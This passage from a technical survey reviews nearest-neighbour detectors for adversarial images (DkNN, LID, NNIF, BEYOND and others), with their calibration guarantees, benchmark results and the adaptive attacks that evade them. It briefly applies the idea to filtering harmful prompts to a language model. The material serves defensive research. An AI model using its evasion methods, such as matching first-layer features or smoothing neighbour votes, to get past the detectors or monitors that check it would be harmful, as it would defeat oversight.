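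For each layer, DkNN computes the input's features and finds the *k* training images whose features are most similar. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so only their directions matter. Comparing the input with every stored vector would be slow, so DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts the stored vectors into buckets where vectors with similar directions usually end up together. It then searches only the buckets that match the input, and may occasionally miss a neighbour as a result.

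Let $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ be the list of *k* labels found at layer λ of a network with $l$ layers. The *nonconformity* of an input $x$ with a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\,i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j\,\}\big|$$

With four layers and *k* = 75, the count runs from 0, when all 300 neighbours have label $j$, to 300, when none of them does.

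### Turning the count into a score

A count of 40 out of 300 might be normal for one set of images and very odd for another. DkNN therefore uses a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled images that the network did not see in training. The defender computes the nonconformity of each calibration image with its true label and keeps the results as a list $A$. For a new input, the *p-value* of label $j$ is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the input's own:

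$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN then returns three things:

$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_j p_j(x), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{j \neq \text{prediction}} p_j(x), \qquad \text{credibility} = \max_j p_j(x)$$

For example, suppose a network has two layers and two classes, cat and dog, and *k* = 3. An input's nearest neighbours are labelled cat, cat and dog in the first layer, and dog, dog and dog in the second. The ten calibration scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5.

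| Candidate label | Disagreeing neighbours, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 0.4 |
| Cat | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 |

The prediction is "dog", with a confidence of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.4. An attack on a cat photograph could easily produce this pattern, because most of the first-layer neighbours are cats. But four of the ten calibration images are at least as mixed, so a defender who rejects inputs with credibility of 0.1 or less would accept this one. Credibility cannot fall that low in this example, because even the most mixed result, three neighbours of each kind, gives both labels a nonconformity of 3 and a p-value of 0.2. With more classes, the neighbours can be spread over more labels, so credibility can drop further.

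In DkNN, *conformal confidence* is high when every label except the predicted one fits the input badly, even if the predicted label also fits badly. It is unrelated to the softmax. Conformal confidence and credibility both come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to predictions. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) give the example of a handwritten 6 that a different kind of classifier misclassified as a 4. The p-value for "4" was 1.43% and the next highest was 1.07%, so the wrong prediction had a conformal confidence of 98.9% and a credibility of 1.4%. They advise trusting a prediction only if its conformal confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least about 5%. Papernot and McDaniel found that conformal confidence was high for most inputs, so they relied on credibility to detect attacks.

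### What calibration guarantees for ordinary data

The calibration set gives credibility a meaning that softmax confidence lacks. Suppose 750 calibration images and one new image are *exchangeable*, which *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) defines as every ordering of them being equally likely. Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. If we compute the nonconformity of each image with its true label, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 751.

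The p-value of the new image's true label is 0.1 or less only if at most 75 calibration scores equal or exceed the image's score for that label. The image's score is then among the 76 highest, which has a probability of at most 76/751, or 10.1%. Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it can't be lower than the p-value of the true label. Therefore, at most 10.1% of ordinary images can have a credibility of 0.1 or less.

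(The usual formula for a p-value counts the new input as well, adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. This removes the extra 0.1% from the bound. It would also change the p-values in the cat and dog example to 5/11 and 2/11, but with 750 calibration images the difference is negligible.)

A credibility threshold therefore also limits the false-alarm rate, regardless of the network's accuracy or the quality of its features. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) tested a threshold of 0.1 on MNIST with their own implementation of the method. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 91.2%, so it rejected about 7.7% of the images that DkNN would have labelled correctly. That is within the 10% limit, but it is high for a data set on which ordinary networks misclassify less than 1% of images.

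Calibration also limits confident errors. If a prediction is wrong and its conformal confidence is at least 99%, the true label must have a p-value of 1% or less, which happens for only about 1% of ordinary inputs. This is a rate over all inputs, and Shafer and Vovk stress that it describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. A particular prediction with 99% conformal confidence can therefore have more than a 1% chance of being wrong. For example, if only 2% of inputs received conformal confidence that high, half of those predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

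The same calibration and guarantee apply to any score, including one minus the softmax probability of the label. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so strange inputs can still get high credibility. Even random scores would satisfy it, though they would be useless for detecting attacks. Only experiments can show whether neighbour counts change under attack in a way that lets DkNN detect it.

### Why the guarantee lapses under attack

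An attacker breaks exchangeability by using knowledge of the network and the calibration set to choose the new input. In the cat and dog example, suppose the attacker adjusts the cat photograph until all six neighbours are dogs. "Dog" then has a nonconformity of 0 and a p-value of 1, while "cat" has a nonconformity of 6 and a p-value of 0. The calibration scores are unchanged, and the wrong prediction has the highest possible conformal confidence and credibility.

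*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) states the problem in terms of *coverage*, the share of inputs whose true label is among the labels that a conformal method keeps as plausible. Calibration on clean data might set coverage at 90%, but an attack that makes the true label look strange enough can reduce it to zero. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a perturbation can also leave the true label in the plausible set but add so many wrong labels that the set is no longer useful, much like an attack that forces a rejection rule to reject an input.

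It is possible to restore the guarantee for changes up to a fixed size. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the nonconformity score of each label, $S(x', y)$, with the lowest score that any input within the attack radius η of the received input $x'$ could have. The clean image $x$ is one of those inputs, so

$$\min_{\|z-x'\|\le\eta} S(z,y) \;\le\; S(x,y)$$

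If the calibrated threshold would have kept the true label for the clean image, it also keeps that label for every attacked version. A detector could use this by answering only when a single label is left. At 90% coverage, an attacker could then get a wrong answer accepted for at most 10% of images. But lower scores let more wrong labels through, so the detector would also reject more clean images.

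Computing the minimum exactly is hard for a large network. One alternative is to add random noise to the input, which makes the average result change slowly as the input moves. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and coverage without an attack is β, then coverage under any ℓ2 change of at most $r$ is at least

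$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.25, a method calibrated for 90% coverage keeps at least 78%, and a defender who needs 90% under attack has to calibrate for 96.3%. The system has to draw new noise for each prediction, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee. An earlier version, in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), needs about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image.

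Calibrating on attacked images is a repair that takes less computation. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that this restores the original guarantee if the attacker uses the same attack with the same perturbation size. In the paper's tests, coverage stayed within two percentage points of the 90% target for a range of nearby sizes. But those tests used the same simple one-step attack for calibration and testing. A defender can't control which attack a real attacker uses, and a more effective attack of the same size could push coverage well below the target.

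DkNN, as Papernot and McDaniel published it, includes none of these repairs. Its calibration is valid for clean images only.

### Results on clean and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They used *k* = 75 throughout, with 750 calibration images each for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB. DkNN's predictions can differ from the network's, but the two were about equally accurate on clean images. The network scored 99.2% on MNIST, 90.6% on SVHN and 93.4% on GTSRB, while DkNN scored 99.1%, 90.9% and 93.6%.

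They then gave the networks images that they had not learned to classify, either from another data set or rotated by 45 degrees.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, but the two columns use different scales. Credibility is also lower on clean images. Sitawarin and Wagner measured a mean credibility of 66% on MNIST, while softmax confidence is nearly always above 80%. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and then count the unfamiliar images detected with each score.

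The neighbours can also help people understand a prediction, unlike a softmax score. A well-known ImageNet network gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to look up the ten nearest training images with that label, and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on green courts. The ball and the background had probably influenced the label, and skin colour may have too. In the MNIST and SVHN tests, they also found images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, and many of those official labels were wrong.

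### Results on attacked images

The main robustness test used three attacks, all aimed only at the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction that increases the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, run with κ = 0, minimises the change to the input.

| Data set | Attack | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, DkNN |
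|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovered the right label for most of the Carlini–Wagner images but fewer than one in five of the BIM images. The difference comes from when each attack stops. With κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner attack stops pushing the image towards the wrong class once that class scores higher than the right one in the last layer. The image is then only just over the decision boundary, and its features in the earlier layers have hardly changed. Most of its neighbours in those layers still have the true label, so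 they outvote the last layer. BIM keeps increasing the loss until it has used all its steps, which moves the features much further into the wrong class.

The neighbour labels on GTSRB support this explanation. Papernot and McDaniel counted how many neighbours in each layer agreed with the network's wrong label, and found particularly few for the Carlini–Wagner images. The smallest perturbations are therefore the easiest to undo, and the 94.4% was measured on images that were barely misclassified. An attacker could raise κ to push an image further past the boundary, even without knowing anything about DkNN.

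These accuracies ignore credibility, which is meant to catch the attacks that DkNN can't correct. Credibility gave a better warning than softmax confidence. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) report that for BIM on GTSRB, softmax confidence was above 0.9 for most attacked images, while credibility peaked at around 0.2. But rejecting an image with a credibility of 0.2 requires a threshold of 0.2, and calibration then allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Papernot and McDaniel plot the distribution of credibility but don't report how many attacks a given threshold would stop.

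More recent applications of DkNN have not always been tested against stronger attacks. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) uses DkNN in a wireless base station to flag unreliable choices of radio beam. It generates its adversarial inputs with FGSM, which did less damage than BIM on all three data sets in the original DkNN experiments.

### The attack on first-layer features

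Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on DkNN itself, assuming an attacker who has the training data. For each image $x$, the attack picks a guide image $g$, which is the image of another class with the closest features in the first layer. It then looks for an altered image $x'$ whose first-layer features $f_1$ match those of the guide:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|f_1(g) - f_1(x')\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \eta$$

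The attack targets the first layer because every later layer is computed from it. If the altered image matches the guide there, its neighbours at every layer should include examples of the guide's class. The attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN images at a radius of 0.1.

They reply to these successes that the altered images would confuse people too. In the examples they show, the digit is either ambiguous or has visibly turned into the wrong one, so they argue that DkNN's answer is hardly a mistake. They conclude that a limit on the norm of the change is a poor way to define an adversarial input, since such images can fall within that limit.

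The radii give this some support. A change of 0.3 is 76 steps out of 255, and 0.1 is about 25 steps, which is three times the usual limit for colour photographs. However, Papernot and McDaniel judged the images by eye and did not ask other people to label them. The ambiguity may also come from the attack they used. First-layer features contain most of an image's detail, so an attack that copies them from a picture of another digit will tend to produce an image that looks like that digit.

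The feature attack, which was designed for DkNN, was also weak, at least on MNIST. Its success rate was only 19.6% at a radius of 0.3. BIM, which makes no use of DkNN, left DkNN with 16.8% accuracy at a radius of 0.25, so DkNN mislabelled about 83% of the images even though the smaller radius allows fewer changes. On SVHN the figures were closer, at 82% for BIM and 70% for the feature attack, and DkNN's ordinary errors on clean images account for most of that gap.

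The published success rates for the feature attack count only changed labels. The attack might still have been the more dangerous one if it had produced high credibility, but when Sitawarin and Wagner repeated it on MNIST at a radius of 0.2, the successful images had a mean credibility of just 0.08. Papernot and Frosst argue that any attack on DkNN should be judged by whether it produces a wrong label with high credibility, since it must do so to get past a threshold. They also don't claim that the underlying network is robust, because DkNN leaves it unchanged.

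An attacker does not have to match the guide so closely. Sitawarin and Wagner, who present a stronger attack, note that it is enough for a large share of the neighbours to have the wrong label. DkNN adds up the disagreements over all layers, so the first layer alone cannot block a wrong prediction. With four layers and *k* = 75, an attacker could leave all 75 first-layer neighbours in the true class and move the other 225 to the wrong one. DkNN would then predict the wrong label, because its nonconformity would be 75, against 225 for the true label. The prediction's credibility would be the share of calibration images with at least 75 disagreeing neighbours, so the attack would be harder to detect on data where ordinary images already have mixed neighbours.

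## Other detectors built on neighbouring training examples

DkNN uses only the labels of an input's training neighbours. Other detectors measure how far away the neighbours are, or check whether they are also the training examples that most influenced the prediction. Several of these methods end with a small classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. Unlike DkNN, these methods need attacked images for training, and their results depend on which attacks produced those images.

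### How fast the neighbours accumulate

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data around a point fill. If dots evenly cover a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of dots inside it. If they evenly fill a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number inside by eight. The rate of growth therefore gives the dimension, and measuring it requires only distances. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random example lies within distance $r$ of the point, the LID at that distance is $rF'(r)/F(r)$, which equals $m$ whenever $F(r)$ grows as $r^m$.

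Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the LID of an input $x$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a clean image are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing the largest distance by each distance gives 4, 2, 1.33 and 1. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 2.37, and the LID estimate is the number of neighbours divided by this sum, 4/2.37, or 1.7. If an attacked image has neighbours at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms add up to only 0.38 and the estimate is 10.5. Multiplying every distance by the same number would change neither estimate, so LID does not measure closeness. Ma and colleagues show two points with the same average distance to their 50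 neighbours but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

They expect attacked images to have the higher LID because, in the manifold picture, an attacker can change every pixel and so push an image off its surface in any of thousands of directions. The altered image's neighbours then probably come from more than one surface, and together they fill more dimensions than any single surface.

The detector computes one LID estimate for each layer of the base model, which gives 26 numbers per image for the CIFAR-10 network that Ma and colleagues used. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability that the image is adversarial, and the defender rejects images above a chosen threshold. Ma and colleagues trained the regression on clean images, attacked copies, and copies with random noise of the same size as the attack. The noisy copies are labelled harmless, so the regression can't simply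 learn to flag any disturbance.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.989 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 0.998 for BIM run for a fixed number of steps, and only 0.824 for FGSM, the simplest attack. A detector trained on FGSM alone still reached 0.933 on Carlini–Wagner images, so it generalised to some extent.

The practical detector follows the theory only loosely. To save time, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images and uses the nearest 20. With ten classes, a batch holds only about ten images of each, so even a clean image must have neighbours from more than one class. Strictly, LID describes the data very close to a point, and these neighbours are farther away. The estimates may still separate attacked images from clean ones, but the argument about surfaces can't be the whole explanation.

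None of these attacks took the detector into account. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with an extra term that lowered the LID in the layer before the softmax. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images against a detector that used only that layer, and on all of them against the full detector. They took this as a sign of robustness, but such widespread failure suggests gradient masking, because the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the change. The attack on the full detector also targeted only one layer.

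Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found weaknesses in LID that an attacker can exploit without knowing anything about the detector. They varied the confidence that the attack aimed for, and they also tested LID on adversarial images made with a different network, where it was ineffective. They concluded from both experiments that LID does little to characterise adversarial inputs in general.

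### Influential examples that are not neighbours

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, by Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), starts from the idea that a network's prediction for an ordinary image should rest on training images similar to it. Their method, NNIF, measures the effect of a training image $z$ on a prediction with an *influence function*:

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^{T}\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

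This approximates how the loss on $x$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. The gradients are with respect to the network's weights θ, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An image with a strongly negative value is *helpful*, meaning it moves the network towards its prediction for $x$, and an image with a strongly positive value is *harmful*.

For each input, NNIF picks the most helpful and most harmful training images, between 10 and 500 of each. It then measures each image's distance from the input in the network's feature space and its rank by distance among all training images. The three most helpful images might rank 2nd, 5th and 11th for a clean photograph, but in the thousands for an adversarial one, since the network has reached its answer without placing the photograph near the examples that support it. A logistic regression on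 the ranks and distances then classifies the input as clean or adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, NNIF reached an AUROC of 0.983 for PGD and 0.995 for Carlini–Wagner. Detection was harder on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. NNIF's AUROC there was 0.966 for PGD but 0.772 for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just over the nearest decision boundary.

The ranks mattered little. With DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 0.9979, compared with 0.9982 for all four kinds of measurement. Cohen and colleagues point out that a defender could therefore replace the regression with a simple threshold on these distances, which would leave fewer parameters for an attacker to steal.

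NNIF's main drawback is that it is slow. Every new input needs an influence score for each of the 49,000 training images. This took so long that, for the test images, Cohen and colleagues scored only a random 10,000 of the training images. They conclude that the method needs to be much faster before anyone can deploy it, especially for real-time use.

They also describe a white-box test, in which the attacker knew the method and the training data but not the detector's parameters. The attack added a term that kept the altered image close to the training images that had been most helpful for the *original* photograph. Detection accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. However, the attack seems poorly designed, because it used the wrong training images. Once the label changes from "cat" to "dog", the detector measures the distance to the images most helpful for the new label, which are mostly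 dogs. The extra term pulled the image back towards cats, which works against changing the label.

### Neighbour counts that are normal for another class

DkNN counts every neighbour with a different label as a disagreement. But some classes resemble each other, so a mixture of labels that is unusual for one class may be normal for another. The detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) therefore learns what mixture is normal for each class in each layer.

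Let $k_i$ be the number of the $k$ neighbours that have label $i$, and let $\pi_{i|c}$ be the share that label $i$ typically has among the neighbours of images of class $c$. The deviation from the normal mixture is

$$T_c = \sum_i k_i \log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_{i|c}}$$

For example, suppose the network labels an input "cat" and its ten neighbours in some layer are four cats and six dogs. If clean images that the network labels "cat" typically have 90% cats and 10% dogs among their neighbours, the deviation from the cat pattern is 4 log(4/9) + 6 log(6/1) = 7.5. If clean images of dogs typically have 30% cats and 70% dogs among their neighbours, the deviation from the dog pattern is only 0.2, so the input's neighbours fit a dog much better than a cat.

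The detector converts each deviation to a p-value, the share of clean images of that class that deviate at least as much, and combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. If $q_c$ is the combined p-value for class $c$ and $\hat{c}$ is the predicted label, the final score is

$$\log\frac{\max_{c\neq\hat{c}}\, q_c}{q_{\hat{c}}}$$

A high score means that the neighbours are abnormal for the predicted class and normal for another. An adversarial input should produce this pattern, because it started out as a natural image of another class. If the predicted class is "cat" with a p-value of 0.01, and "dog" has a p-value of 0.6, the score is log 60, or 4.1. The defender sets the threshold on clean images to give the desired false-alarm rate, so the method needs no attacked images.

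Raghuram and colleagues report average precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, averaged over different thresholds. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.97 for Carlini–Wagner images with κ = 0 and 0.77 for PGD with a tiny radius of 1/255. Leaving out the comparison with other classes lowered the PGD figure to 0.75. Using only the final layer lowered it to 0.74, so the earlier layers added little on this network. They added more on SVHN, where average precision was 0.63 with only the final layer and 0.74 with all layers.

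The method is also fast for its kind, taking 2.7 minutes for each round of testing on CIFAR-10, compared with 12 for DkNN and almost 50 for LID. It is faster partly because it compresses the features before the search, for example from 65,536 numbers to 330 in one layer. Raghuram and colleagues ran DkNN and LID as originally published, without compression.

They also designed an attack on neighbour counts. The attacker knows the whole network and the general method, but perhaps not the threshold or the layers used. A count jumps whenever a training image enters or leaves the set of neighbours, so the attack replaces it with a smooth function of distance and then raises the target class's total relative to the true class's. The detector outperformed its competitors in most of these tests, although one version did much worse on MNIST as the permitted change to the image grew. They counted an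 attack as successful once it changed the label that the neighbours supported, whether or not the final score stayed below the threshold, so an attacker who targeted the score itself should do better.

### Neighbours from a billion photographs

If an adversarial image lies off the surface of natural images, a large enough collection of photographs should contain real images close to the one it was made from. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) tested this with up to 50 billion images from a social media site. The system replaces every input with its neighbours and classifies those, so it doesn't reject any inputs.

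The system computes the input's features in a late layer of an ImageNet network and finds the 50 stored images with the closest features. It has already run the classifier on every stored image, so it only needs to look up the 50 softmax outputs and average them. Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class, and the classifier is unsure about them. To reduce their effect, each output gets the weight

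$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{21} (\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m)^3$$

where $\hat{s}_1$ is the highest probability in the output, $\hat{s}_2$ the next highest, and so on. The weight is close to 20 when one label has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the output is even.

The attacker used PGD against the classifier, with a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm was 6% of the image's, and did not know about the neighbour search.

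| Stored images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (classifier alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% |
| 100 million from Flickr | 61.3% | 30.9% |
| 1 billion with hashtags matching ImageNet classes | 68.1% | 46.2% |
| 50 billion chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% |

Each doubling of a collection added a roughly constant number of percentage points of accuracy. Choosing relevant images added 1 to 4 points at equal collection size. The 50-billion-image collection did worse than the one-billion-image collection partly because its images were less relevant and partly because its features had to be compressed more heavily to fit in storage. Features from earlier layers were less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

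Dubey and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the input's features away from those of its current neighbours. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the same image collection as the defender. It remained effective when the attacker had a different collection of the same size, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the overlap between the two collections grew. They argue that an attacker would struggle in practice to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. They may be right, but if the collection leaked, the defender couldn't replace it as easily as a cryptographic key.

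### Robust features

All of these methods use the base model's features, and an attack on an ordinary network can move those features a long way. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) tested features from an adversarially trained network instead. Its method, DAEkNN, classifies an input by the labels of its neighbours in two layers. It searches both the clean training images and attacked copies of them, and gives more weight to whichever set has the closer neighbours.

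| Features | Classified by | Clean accuracy | 10 steps of PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 92.2% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary | Clean neighbours | 91.8% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary | Clean and attacked neighbours | 86.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Softmax | 85.6% | 31.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean neighbours | 79.9% | 46.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean and attacked neighbours (DAEkNN) | 78.4% | 50.5% |

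On CIFAR-10, neighbours in ordinary features gave no protection, even though the attack targeted only the network's loss. Robust features accounted for most of the improvement, and the attacked copies added just under four percentage points.

It is less clear that neighbours beat the softmax on the same robust features. PGD attacked the softmax and affected the neighbours only as a side effect, so the softmax's 31.6% and the neighbours' 46.7% come from attacks of unequal strength. Wang and colleagues also trained their network at a radius of 4/255, half the radius of the attack. The network from Mądry and colleagues, trained at the full 8/255, came within a percentage point of 46.7% without using neighbours and was more accurate on clean images.

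Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, made the same comparison on ImageNet, with features trained for the purpose. Their network outputs an ordinary softmax and a list of 128 numbers for comparing images. During training, PGD attacks the softmax, and an extra loss pulls the attacked image's 128 numbers towards those that a separate, ordinarily trained network gives for the clean original. At test time, the system can use either the softmax or a vote of the 50 nearest training images, weighted by similarity.

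| Training | Classified by | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 30 steps | PGD, 500 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 0.7% | not given | not given |
| Ordinary | Neighbours | 15.1% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| THAT | Softmax | 54.7% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| THAT | Neighbours | 35.4% | 29.2% | 27.7% |

From the first two rows, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that neighbours resist PGD better than the softmax does. In the last two rows, however, the softmax is 16 to 19 points more accurate than the neighbours after adversarial training, at equal numbers of steps, even though the attack targets the softmax. The neighbours' advantage on the ordinary network may only mean that the attack did not need to move the features any further once the softmax was wrong.

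(These accuracies are high for ImageNet because the attacker had to reach one randomly chosen label out of 1,000. Any wrong label would have been much easier.)

Robust features can also greatly reduce the amount of stored data needed. In the setting that Dubey and colleagues used, THAT's features reached 45.6% accuracy with 1.3 million training images, almost the same as the 46.2% from a billion images. This comparison favours THAT, which used a deeper network. With networks of equal depth, THAT reached 35.3% with the ImageNet images, against the 28.6% that Dubey and colleagues reported. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues list that 28.6% as 23.5%, which makes the gap look larger.

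### Self-supervised and foundation-model features

More recent detectors often take their features from a second network trained without labels. This *self-supervised* training typically teaches the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, such as a rotated copy and one with shifted colours. Small changes should therefore affect its features less than they affect an ordinary classifier's.

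*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022; published at ICML 2024) proposed BEYOND, which uses a self-supervised network but no stored examples. Its "neighbours" are 50 altered copies of the input itself, though they generally aren't near the input in pixel space, since a rotation changes most pixel values. BEYOND counts how many copies get the same label from the self-supervised network as the base model gave the input, and how many have features similar to the input's. It rejects the input if either count is too low. The thresholds are set using only clean images, with a false-alarm rate of 5% in the tests.

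Against attacks not designed to evade it, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, BEYOND caught 82.8% of PGD images and 93.4% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it caught 89.8% of PGD images and 84.3% of AutoAttack images, but only 61.1% of FGSM images.

He and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack needs a large change to mislead the network about all the copies, but a small one to keep their features similar to the input's. Their results support this only for small attacks. Under an attack designed for detectors, robust accuracy was 88.4% at a radius of 0.01 but 13.8% at 8/255. They report 94.5% at 8/255 when the base model is adversarially trained. This can't be robust accuracy with detection as defined earlier, because that can't exceed clean accuracy, and none of their combined systems had a clean accuracy above 92.8%.

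He and colleagues also retested LID and DkNN, with much worse results than earlier papers had reported. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

| Tested by | LID, PGD or BIM | LID, Carlini–Wagner | DkNN, PGD | DkNN, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.998 | 0.989 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.932 | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.969 |
| He and colleagues | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.512 | 0.615 |

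The base models and attack settings differ from row to row, and Cohen and colleagues helped DkNN by training a regression on its p-values. But LID had examples of the attacks in its training data in all three rows, and its AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner attack still fell from near perfect to near chance. Raghuram and colleagues also found that LID did badly in nearly all their tests. A high score for one of these detectors is evidently a poor guide to how well it will do on a different network, even when the attacker ignores the detector.

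#### Storing examples of attacks

Another way to use neighbours is to store attacked images alongside clean ones and check which kind surrounds the input. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) build a graph linking the input to nearby stored examples of both kinds, then classify the graph with a second network. In the tests by He and colleagues, this detector's AUROC for PGD was 0.914 when its training data included PGD images, but 0.631 when the only attacked images in that data were Carlini–Wagner ones.

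The same design could protect a language model with a filter that compares the features of each new prompt with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts. The filter would probably have the same weakness, since a new kind of harmful prompt might not resemble any stored one.

*Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li et al., 2024) compares images with learned prototypes rather than with individual examples. Each prototype represents a group of similar images. Li et al. report better detection than earlier methods, including ones trained on attacks.

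#### Attacking the distance itself

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many uses, have made neighbour distances popular for finding defects in manufactured goods. A system stores the features of patches from a few photographs of normal products, then flags a product if any of its patches is far from all the stored ones. This task differs from detecting adversarial inputs because the attack targets the neighbour score itself.

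Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied such a system with features from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, and four normal photographs of each product. A neighbour search has no useful gradient, so they trained a small network to predict the neighbour distance from the features and attacked that network instead. DINOv2's features were not robust enough on their own, so they trained a second small network to move disturbed features back towards clean ones, without retraining DINOv2 itself. This defence raised the AUROC under attack by about 27% over the undefended system, reduced clean accuracy by at most 3%, and remained effective against attacks designed to account for it.

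## Attacks designed for nearest-neighbour detectors

A vote among training neighbours looks hard to attack because it changes in jumps. Suppose that an input's five nearest training images are three cats and two dogs. A slight change to the input alters all five distances, but the vote can change only when another image replaces one of the five. The vote's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

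Only the counting causes this problem. The network's features change smoothly with the input, and so do their distances to the stored features, so an attacker can keep the distances and replace the count with a smooth function.

### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

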